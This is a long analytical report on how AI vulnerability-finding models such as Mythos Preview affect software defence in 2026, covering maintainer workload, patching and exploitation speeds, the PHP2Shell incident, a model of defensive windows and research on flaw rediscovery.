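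Checking reported flaws can take maintainers a lot of work, as it did for the code library curl. Mythos Preview had found only one minor flaw in curl in the spring, but by 6 November curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment.

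Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 25 reports they had settled, while the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the firms reviewed only 17% of all findings and counted a bug as real even if the maintainer saw no reason to fix it. Curl is also an extreme case, since others had already audited it heavily. But the maintainers' judgement matters more for the workload, because they have to read every report and decide what to do with it.

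The model's severity ratings add to the problem. Cornelißen cites an analysis, quoted by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Maintainers who can't trust the ratings have no quick way to choose which report to read first. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public posts, which attackers can also read. It made the change because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

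### Did any of this prevent attacks?

Nobody has measured how many attacks Glasswing prevented, but Anthropic's May report describes one case in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, so the case did not involve fixing software.

Garrity asked whether attackers had used the flaws Anthropic found. He traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, to Anthropic. That was about 0.5% of the year's entries, and attackers had used only two of the 442. He took this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings. But attacks would also be rare if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, so the low number doesn't show whether the programme was useful. The catalogue also leaves out much of the partners' work. As Cornelißen points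 out, outsiders can't count the flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and fix quietly.

A proper estimate would have to show which flaws attackers would have found without Anthropic's help, and how soon. One could compare attacks on software searched using Mythos Preview with attacks on similar software that wasn't, but the partners' figures are not public in enough detail. Almost all the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model and benefits if both the danger and the programme look large. Anthropic considers the number of patches a slower but more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws.

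## How does the speed of patching compare with the speed of attack?

Attackers can study a fix from the day it comes out, before many owners of affected systems have installed it. Researchers measure the speed of attack and the speed of patching separately. Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the release of a fix to the first known attack on the flaw, and it is negative if the attack came first. Time-to-patch is the number of days an organisation takes to install an available fix on its affected systems.

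### What the figures show

Attackers have become much faster. The mean time-to-exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to figures from Mandiant, Google's security business, reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

Defenders, meanwhile, have become slower. The American telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA records flaws that attackers have used. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026) reports that the median time to fully patch one of these flaws rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, and the share that organisations had fully patched fell from 38% to 26%.

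Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. The median organisation had 11 flaws from the list to patch in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four, a typical organisation may have fixed as many flaws in 2025 as in 2024. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an overall share.

The harm from late patching now shows up in breach data. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of the breaches where Verizon knew the entry point, up from 20% a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report.

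### Why one number cannot be subtracted from the other

The 50-day difference between minus 7 and 43 days is a poor measure of how long an average organisation spends open to attack, because the two figures describe different things.

Time-to-exploit covers only flaws that somebody attacked, and these are rare. The known-exploited list held just over 1,500 flaws in February 2026, after several years of additions. VulnCheck found that 442 flaws made up about 0.5% of the year's entries in the public catalogue, which implies nearly 90,000 new entries in 2026 alone. As far as anyone knows, attackers never use most published flaws, so Mandiant's mean doesn't show how soon they will attack a typical one.

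A few zero-days can also pull the mean far down. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth 160 days before it. The mean is minus 7 days, even though an organisation that patches within a week is safe from nine of the ten. The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days.

Fast patching helps even against a zero-day. At least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint before a fix existed, and at least three more did so afterwards, including one that installed ransomware. A quick update would have stopped the later groups, though not the earlier ones.

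The two measurements also start at different points. Mandiant counts from the release of the fix, while Verizon appears to count from the day an organisation detects the flaw on its systems, which may be later. And if organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, the 43-day median presumably covers only those repairs, so the typical flaw stayed open longer.

The recorded date of the first attack also depends on what investigators happen to find. In September 2025 criminals emailed Oracle's customers claiming to have stolen their documents, and Mandiant later found evidence of break-ins from August. Discoveries like this lower the mean even when attackers haven't changed their behavior.

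The two series are still useful for following trends, but they are not evidence about the newest models. Verizon's data end in October 2025, six months before Project Glasswing. Mandiant's mean had already fallen below zero in 2024, when AI models were far weaker at hacking. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant acknowledges that attackers were using AI to work faster, but it does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. It still attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and organisational failures.

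### How a fix gives away the flaw

Anyone with copies of a program from before and after a patch can compare them. If the new version checks something the old one did not, the old one probably had a flaw at that point. Open-source projects make this comparison easy because they publish every change, sometimes before users can install the patch. With commercial software, an attacker usually has to compare the compiled programs, which takes more skill.

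Each patch therefore makes updated machines safer and the remaining ones less safe. When defenders use a window to fix thousands of flaws, their patches also help attackers find those flaws, and owners who were already behind on updates have more to install.

Turning a lead into a working attack used to take a specialist days or weeks, and AI is making it much cheaper. In Lee's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 did it for about $1,000 per attack. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that this is only one of several steps. The Firefox attack could copy files from a visitor's computer, but an attacker would still have to build a malicious website and get people to visit it.

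Lambert had argued earlier in October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without much visible damage. By the end of October, after a wave of critical disclosures including the PHP2Shell flaws, he was less sure that "fine" was the right word.

### PHP2Shell: two years to agree on a fix

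PHP is an open-source programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two critical flaws in how PHP handles memory when a request fails. Either could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in.

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024 while fixing something else. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes from the makers of many add-ons. With the team deciding by consensus and nobody aware of a practical attack, work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure".

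Earlier in 2026 the Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos, but it says other searches showed how serious the problem was. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July, as part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. Wiz, another security firm, reported it on 24 August. Three groups of defenders reported the flaw within two weeks of each other, so attackers with similar tools could probably have found it too.

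The fix came out 71 days after Calif's report. During that time the Foundation prepared it under an embargo, an agreement among everyone who knows about a flaw to keep it secret until a set date. Close to 100 companies took part, according to a Foundation board member. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the aim was for the largest web hosts to have the fix ready before the public release.

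### From the first hint to the release

On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, which distributes ready-made builds of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, says the company found the flaw itself that night, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*).

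On **Saturday 17 October**, Chainguard received the full details, which matched some of its own findings. That day, one of Amazon's honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) logged an attempt to use PHP2Shell. The attempt came through an anonymising network, and Amazon could not tell how the attacker knew of the flaw. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's analysis and other reports from those weeks.

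At about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, the catalogue numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online, without technical details. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person responsible did not know about the restrictions. The Foundation moved the release forward from 22 to 21 October. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), it did not publish at once because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. At around 20:00 Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread.

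On Wednesday 21 October, Amazon saw more attempts from about 02:00, apparently by several attackers. Chainguard published builds containing the fix at 07:41, and the official release followed at 14:00. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that developer Daniel Scherzer submitted the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours of sleep.

Chainguard's release is still disputed. Lorenc says other security companies had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, the Foundation board member, replies that those companies had seen only people "probing, trying to exploit", and the Foundation knew of no working exploit at the time. The Foundation objects that attackers could study Chainguard's builds for six hours while everyone else waited. Amazon's records fit both accounts, since several attackers were active that morning but Amazon could not say whether their attempts would have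 worked on real systems.

Lorenc's other reason for releasing early was that Chainguard had found the flaw so easily, and this deserves more attention than the dispute about attacks. A hint that PHP has a serious flaw narrows the search from all software to one program, and a good model may be able to find the flaw overnight. If so, an embargo has to hide the existence of a flaw as well as its details, and Tuesday's leak was more damaging than it looked. But Lorenc is defending his own decision, and Chainguard has experts and tools that many attackers lack.

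### Who patched and who shut down

Many operators took their sites offline rather than wait. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that hundreds of sites went offline, including some run by governments. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that some did so even before the release.

Large hosts could patch quickly. DreamHost had updated its entire network by 22 October, compared with Verizon's median of 43 days, and its customers did not have to do the work themselves. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators elsewhere spent the first day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had installed.

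Others could not patch, because the fixes cover only PHP 8.2 and later. Greig cites an analysis by the security service VirusTotal, which found PHP on 5.1 million internet addresses. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, reported a version that no longer receives updates. Many servers hide their version, so the true share is probably higher. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Machines that are never patched have no time-to-patch, so a median that leaves them out makes defenders look faster than they are.

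### The attacks that followed

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the release. By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory's sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) says that 171 of those addresses had gone from probing to sending harmful code.

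Very few attempts are known to have worked. Adel Karimi, a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins on a honeypot, but he had set it up to be easy to attack. On 23 October, Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but it withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

The most serious known case came to light on 25 October. The security company Dream found traces of what it believed was an AI-assisted Chinese campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some in a US government-affiliated network. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in the operating system. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes what is apparently the same campaign, with 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries.

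The flaws were hard to exploit because an attack depends on the arrangement of a server's memory, which other visitors' requests keep changing. The security practitioner Adrian Sanabria concluded on 26 October that none of the publicly available exploits worked. Calif and another security firm, Trail of Bits, had working exploits but kept them private. Trail of Bits' chief executive described his exploit as reliable against standard configurations under load, so the difficulty would not have stopped the most skilled attackers for long.

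PHP2Shell also shows how much a time-to-exploit figure depends on what counts as an attack. The figure was minus 4 days when measured to Amazon's first recorded attempt, but plus 3 days when measured to Karimi's evidence of successful break-ins, dated 24 October. Using the publication of exploit code would give an even later date, and Sanabria cites research by the company Root Evidence which found that published code is a poor guide to what criminals have.

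Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. The small number of known victims doesn't show that it was, since some attacks may have failed only because the largest hosts had patched or sites were offline. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of mass hacks, credits luck and the embargo, which largely held. On 21 October site owners knew that a critical flaw affected most of the web and that a video showed it being exploited. They could not yet know how unreliable the attack would be, so closing a site for a few hours was a sensible precaution.

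### The rest of "Black October"

Other software besides PHP also needed urgent attention. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) reported that the makers of Node.js, which also runs many websites, had announced a security release for the same Wednesday. Critical flaws in GitLab, where companies store and build their software, became public in the same period, and people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency response teams were under strain. Late in the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars, though Lambert doubts that we can learn much about AI from this, because such exchanges have a long history of thefts.

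Before October, AI had already added to the workload of people who handle security flaws. PHP's security team had published 15 flaws since July and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Lorenc says Chainguard had been handling hundreds of disclosures a day for three months.

PHP's own emergency continued after 21 October. A third flaw became public two days later. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation left the repair to a routine release because an attack needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings. What appears to be the same flaw was still unpatched on 19 November, when *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) described it as one that lets attackers run code remotely. By then, attackers had known of the flaw for almost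 four weeks, and even diligent site owners had no official patch to install.

That day's release repaired seven critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). News of phpAfterShell, a flaw that reopened the same route of attack, came four days later (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). An incomplete fix is especially useful to attackers because they can learn from it where to look while part of the flaw is still open. Site owners who had updated within hours in October had to update again in November.

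## How much defensive work fits into a few months, and what should come first?

A flaw that defenders find on the last day of a window is still unfixed when the window closes. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, then write and release a fix, and every owner of the software has to install it. How much defenders achieve in a window therefore depends on both how fast a model finds flaws and how long these later steps take.

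### A model with three numbers

Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate of r per day, the window lasts W days, and the steps after finding take L days altogether. Defenders finish with a flaw L days after they find it, so they have to find it at least L days before the window closes. The number they deal with in time is

r × (W − L)

or none at all if L is longer than W.

This example uses a 180-day window and a guess of 30 days for checking. Fixing and release take 14 days, the average Anthropic gave in May for serious flaws. Installation takes 43 days, the median in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). L is then 87 days, and W − L is 93. A model that finds ten flaws a day will find 1,800 in the window, but by the end a typical organisation will have installed fixes for only the 930 found in the first 93 days. Some of the other 870 will have public fixes, which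 attackers can study before many owners have installed them.

These inputs are generous. The 14-day figure probably excludes flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed, and PHP's developers took 71 days to go from a report to a release. If we use 71 days instead of 14, only flaws from the first 36 days count.

The Mythos Preview window opened on 7 April and was also shorter than 180 days, at about 146. Subtracting the 87 days leaves 59, so the useful part of the search ended around 5 June. By this reckoning, the 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June had about three useful days. Companies searching their own code could skip much of the checking, and without the 30 days for that step they had about a month. Customers who got Mythos 5 scans on 21 August could protect only software that they could fix and update themselves within days.

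Defenders don't know W in advance, and theft of the model's weights could end a window overnight, so they have good reason to deal with the most dangerous flaws first rather than plan as if they had the full 180 days.

### Which step to speed up

A day saved adds r flaws to the total, whichever step it comes from. The longest step therefore usually offers the most room for improvement. This is what happens in the 180-day example, at ten flaws a day, if defenders halve the time for one step:

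| Change | L in days | Useful days of searching | Flaws dealt with in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 93 | 930 |
| Fixing takes 7 days, not 14 | 80 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Checking takes 15 days, not 30 | 72 | 108 | 1,080 |
| Installation takes 21.5 days, not 43 | 65.5 | 114.5 | 1,145 |

Faster installation helps much more when the window is short. In a 90-day window, it would raise the number of flaws the same organisations deal with in time from 30 to 245.

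Doubling the rate at which flaws are found would help more than any change in the table, because it would raise r × (W − L) to 1,860. But it would help that much only if reviewers, maintainers and system administrators could all handle twice as many flaws, which they could not in 2026.

### When finding outruns checking

Suppose a model finds 90 flaws a day and reviewers can check 30 a day, in order of discovery. They will finish checking the flaws from day 10 on day 30, and those from day 41 on day 123. If fixing a flaw and installing the fix takes 57 days, reviewers must check it by day 123 for the fix to be in place when the window closes on day 180. Flaws found from day 42 onwards will therefore be checked too late. Defenders deal with 3,690 flaws in time, the same number as if the model had found only 30 a day.

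One advantage of a large backlog is that reviewers can pick out the worst flaws. But this requires reliable severity ratings, and Claude rated far more flaws as high or critical than maintainers did.

Anthropic's open-source search had a similar imbalance. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch them* reproduces the counts for 22 May, when outside firms had checked 1,900 suspected flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic put that number at 6,376. On an average day between those dates, Mythos Preview and other Claude models added about 91 suspected flaws, the firms checked about 27, and the number of known fixes rose by about three.

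Human checking, which Anthropic calls the "rate limiting step", limited the number of reviewed reports, but fixing bugs was an even tighter limit. Reports to maintainers grew by about 21 a day, partly because Anthropic sent many without an outside check. That is more than six times the rate of known fixes, so extra reviewers would mainly have lengthened the maintainers' queue.

At three fixes a day, maintainers would need just over four years to clear the roughly 4,500 reported flaws that have no known fix. This estimate is crude, because Anthropic misses some fixes and maintainers may choose not to fix minor flaws. But most of the flaws reported by 22 May still had no known fix in November, so 14 days is far too short an assumption for open-source software as a whole.

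Anthropic now considers how serious a flaw is and how many reports a project already has before contacting the maintainers. Slower reporting has a drawback too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. Any effort spent checking and writing up those flaws was largely wasted.

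*Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, argues that human capacity to check reported flaws cannot grow with demand, and that the resulting backlog forced curl and others to close programmes that paid for such reports. The claim about capacity is too strong over several years, but about right for a window of a few months. Ee and Kraprayoon note that training skilled security staff could take years, and higher pay mostly moves existing specialists between employers.

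Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, warns that handing out models without the capacity to check their results produces "noise without signal". Many defenders have never searched for flaws and have no basis for judging a model's findings. During a window, an extra dollar would therefore often do more good spent on maintainers' time, or on a tested fix to accompany each report, than on more searching.

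### The last machines to get the fix

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of only 9 days from detecting a known exploited flaw to closing it. Abbasi was writing for Qualys, the security company that supplied the patching records for Verizon's report. The 9 days cover a single case, such as one flaw on one machine, while Verizon's 43 days appear to measure how long an organisation takes to fix a flaw everywhere. If installation takes 9 days, the example leaves 127 useful days of searching. But an attacker may need only one unpatched machine to get in, so 43 days is a better guide to when an organisation is safe.

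In 2025, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw as exploited, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% of cases, or 47 million, had no prospect of a near-term fix.

Abbasi concludes that no gradual increase in staff or tools can close this gap, and recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells. The records also support a less gloomy reading. The number of cases rose from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025. Applying the 28-day percentages to those totals, organisations closed roughly 216 million cases within four weeks in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, an increase of almost 60%. Part of that increase may come from Qualys monitoring more machines, but it is still hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what human teams can do. The share of cases closed within four weeks fell because the total number grew faster, by 78%.

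Automation could shorten installation considerably, but a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Administrators test updates to avoid such failures. Anthropic advises them to test and install faster. That makes sense for an office laptop that someone can restore in an hour, but a hospital has much more to lose if an update shuts down its systems.

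### Systems that nobody can patch in time

Factories, power grids and water plants depend on industrial controllers, small computers that open valves and run motors. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations with such equipment. Only 15% installed patches monthly or more often, and in most industries the usual interval was three months or longer. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and nearly half feared that patching would stop operations.

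A plant that installs updates once a year waits an average of six months for a fix, which is as long as the 180-day window. Many older controllers will never get a fix because their makers no longer issue patches. For these machines L is infinite, and finding more flaws helps only if the owner can protect the machines in another way.

Ee and Kraprayoon call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations". They have old equipment and small security budgets, and they compete with banks for specialists. Until now they have survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had other targets. Cheap AI attacks would remove that protection. In April, IAPS reported that Mythos Preview had failed to complete an attack on an industrial network simulated by AISI. By 22 May, according to Anthropic, the model had completed attacks on both of AISI's simulated networks, apparently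 including that one.

Several measures protect a machine even if it hasn't been patched. Its owner can take it off the internet, so that an attacker has to break into something else first. Separating the office network from the one that runs the pumps keeps a hacked office laptop from sending them commands. If logging in requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, a stolen password is not enough. Detailed logs help staff notice an intruder who gets past all this, and a rehearsed recovery plan shortens any outage.

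These measures work against different parts of an attack. PHP2Shell needed no login, so stronger login checks would not have kept attackers out of an exposed web server. They could still have stopped attackers from using passwords found there to reach other systems. Taking the server off the internet would have kept them out, but a public website has to stay reachable.

In the model, these measures skip finding, checking and fixing, so L is only the time it takes to put them in place. They also protect against flaws nobody has found yet. Owners can start before a window opens, and they may need to, because this work can also be slow. Verizon looked at how outside suppliers dealt with weaknesses in their cloud accounts. The suppliers corrected half of the missing or badly configured second-factor logins within a month, but only 23% of suppliers corrected all of theirs. They took almost eight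 months to resolve half of the cases of weak passwords and wrongly set permissions.

The barriers can also have flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon cite Mandiant's finding that the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon used flaws in devices from Fortinet, Ivanti and Cisco to get into critical networks. An operator who relies on a firewall to protect an old controller should patch the firewall before almost anything else.

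IAPS proposes a separate version of Project Glasswing for industrial technology, run by US national laboratories with AI developers and equipment makers. At the time of the proposal, Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric did not appear to be among Anthropic's partners. Such a project could produce fixes for controllers that these companies still support, but operators would have to install fixes more than once a year to benefit within a window of a few months.

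### What to do first

The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States advised company leaders in June to prepare within months. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) lists five actions, beginning with cutting unnecessary connections and isolating systems that don't need to be exposed. The other four, in order, are faster patching, dealing with unsupported systems, tighter control over who can log in, and preparation for incidents. The agencies don't explain the order, but it suits an operator with a long L, who can disconnect a system today but may wait months for a patch.

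*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, puts patching first. It recommends using the best models to find flaws and help repair them, and later adding AI systems that watch for attacks and respond at once. CSIS acknowledges that the strongest results for automated monitoring and repair still come from trials. It therefore makes sense to start with patching, which organisations already know how to do.

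CSIS writes mainly for the US government, which largely explains why its advice differs from the agencies' list. A water company cannot write a patch for its supplier's software, but Congress can pay someone to do so, and CSIS wants Congress to fund open-source projects, small firms and local utilities. CSIS also opposes letting intelligence agencies keep secret any flaws that the government finds when it tests new models before release. A rival could find the same flaws within months, so CSIS wants the government to use any lead to fix them.

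For patching itself, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies in June to repair the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off the rest. The order ranks flaws by four questions:

- Can people outside the organisation reach the affected system?
- Have attackers already used the flaw?
- Can they automate the attack?
- How much control would it give them?

Deadlines for security updates range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets all four of the directive's criteria, CyberScoop reports. In some cases they must also check whether attackers got in before the patch. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, set 7 December as the deadline for adopting matching rules.

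Installing a fix in 3 days instead of 43 would raise the useful part of the 180-day window from 93 days to 133. But the second question is a poor guide during a window. Attackers cannot have used a flaw that only defenders know about, so it cannot meet all four criteria, however dangerous it is. Abbasi found that the organisations with the best patching records don't wait for CISA to list a flaw as exploited. They act on other signs that attackers are likely to want it, sometimes weeks earlier. In 2025, organisations closed about 12% of cases before the listing.

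### A "Warp Speed" for cyber defence

Ee and Kraprayoon want a programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US government's effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. It would choose whom to help first (triage), turn models into tools that defenders can use (translation), and distribute those tools.

They consider the official term "critical infrastructure" too broad for triage, since it includes shopping malls. They would start with energy, water, transport and communications among civilian services, and with the systems that control nuclear weapons among military ones. They would also prioritize software that many sectors depend on. They would turn to hardware later, if capacity allowed. Flaws in chips are rare, but the affected machines can stay in use for decades.

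One way to rank defenders is by reach, which favours companies that protect many others, such as cloud providers. Another is by consequence, which favours places where a break-in would do the most damage.

Suppose a team can help either a security provider with 5,000 small business customers or one water utility. Its help would cut the yearly chance of a serious attack from 2% to 1%, for each business or for the utility. If an attack costs a small business $200,000, helping the provider prevents an expected $10 million of damage a year (5,000 × 0.01 × $200,000). If losing its water costs the city $100 million a day, helping the utility prevents an expected $1 million of damage a year for each day an outage would last. The team should choose the provider if the utility could recover within ten days, and the utility if recovery would take longer.

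Recovery time can therefore reverse the ranking, and Ee and Kraprayoon recommend taking it into account. They suggest that a power grid with good fail-safes might recover in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. The example counts only money, so possible deaths would strengthen the case for the utility. But the provider can update its service once for all its customers, so its L is much shorter. A government can often help both at once, because the provider needs software engineers and access to a model, while the utility mostly needs people who can rearrange its network without stopping the pumps.

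Translation is the hardest part to fit into a window. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that national laboratories build digital twins, detailed simulations of real control systems, so that developers can test defensive tools without endangering a working plant. Operators would then try the tools, report problems, and keep control of critical decisions until the tools proved reliable. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, including a simulated hospital for testing. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to build them for customers with little money.

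Ee and Kraprayoon give no timetable for this. Building a tool, testing it and winning the trust of a regulated hospital could easily take longer than six months, so work that starts when a window opens may not be ready until the next one.

One proposal for distribution is to send engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities, perhaps through a national service programme. This could start before any new tool exists, since engineers can already disconnect exposed machines and set up stronger logins.

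The US government has built one part of such a programme. On 14 July it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates reports of software flaws. Aspen Digital welcomed it, but found no public explanation of how it would choose which patches come first or help organisations that lack the means to install them. Gold Eagle also came late for the Mythos Preview window, which had about 48 days left. In the example, fixing a flaw and installing the patch alone take 57 days. Even if Gold Eagle had passed a flaw on to the software maker on its first day, a typical organisation would still have been vulnerable when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

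## Which defensive gains outlast the next, stronger model?

Some of the work defenders do in a window keeps its value afterwards, but they have to repeat other work with every new model. A durable gain still protects once attackers have the same model as the defenders or a stronger one, while a perishable gain loses most of its value at that point. Taking a water pump off the internet is a durable gain, because even the best model can't send commands over a connection that doesn't exist. An AI monitor is a perishable gain if it catches intruders only because it is more capable than the attackers' model.

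Patches are harder to classify. A good patch removes its flaw permanently, but an attacker may need only one or two other flaws to get in. If a program has few flaws, defenders might remove nearly all of them during an exclusive-access window, leaving little for a stronger model to find. But if its flaws are practically endless, the next attacker will be almost as well off after a thousand fixes as before. Computer scientists were already arguing about this twenty years before Mythos Preview.

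### Can defenders run out of flaws to fix?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared two ways a flaw can come to light. If a well-meaning researcher finds it first, attackers learn of it when the fix comes out, and they go after machines whose owners haven't updated. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If an attacker finds the flaw first, a period of secret attacks comes before the public ones and adds a cost, C_priv. A researcher who finds a flaw and keeps quiet does harm only if an attacker later finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. Publishing a fix therefore reduces the expected damage only if

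p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 50%.

Rescorla estimated p from the rate at which people were finding flaws. A falling rate would suggest that flaws were running out and that others would eventually find each remaining one. A steady rate would suggest that there were so many flaws that two people would seldom find the same one. Using a US government database of published flaws, he could not rule out a steady rate. Even with assumptions that favoured depletion, finding half the flaws in a piece of software took roughly three years. He suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to faster patching and recovery.

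Rescorla also admitted that his data were poor. In June 2004, someone on a mailing list objected that people very often find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, got a different answer from better data. They traced each flaw reported in the operating system OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005 back to the version that introduced it, so they could count the 87 flaws present from the start separately from those added by later code. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Of the seven statistical models they tried, only one fitted the data. It implied that about 68% of the old flaws had been found, which would leave roughly 42. But progress was slow, and finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years.

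In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that both programs became less vulnerable over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

The number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) used a decade of data to conclude that circumstances outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was 27 years old, so it entered the code at about the time Ozment and Schechter's data begin. It went unnoticed throughout their study and for two decades afterwards. Their 68% could cover only the kinds of flaw that people were able to find in 2005. A better model can therefore find many more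 flaws in code where earlier searchers had found nearly all they could.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often independent parties find the same software flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that at least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

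*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits built over 14 years. Outsiders found and disclosed under 1% of the underlying flaws in a typical 90-day period, about 5.7% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

The RAND rate may be lower because the two studies compared different people. Everyone in Herr and colleagues' data was reporting flaws to software makers. Ablon and Bogart compared secretive exploit builders with public researchers, two groups that may look for different flaws and use different tools. Automated testing, for example, often finds different flaws than an expert does by reading the code.

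Under Rescorla's formula, if attackers would find 12.7% of the same flaws anyway, publishing a fix is worthwhile only if secret attacks do nearly seven times as much damage as public ones. With an overlap of 5.7%, they would have to do more than 16 times as much. A low overlap can mean that flaws are so common that an attacker will simply use another, or so hard to find that the attacker would probably have missed this one. The fix changes little in either case. But with an overlap of 90%, publishing is worthwhile even when secret attacks do only an eighth as much damage as public ones.

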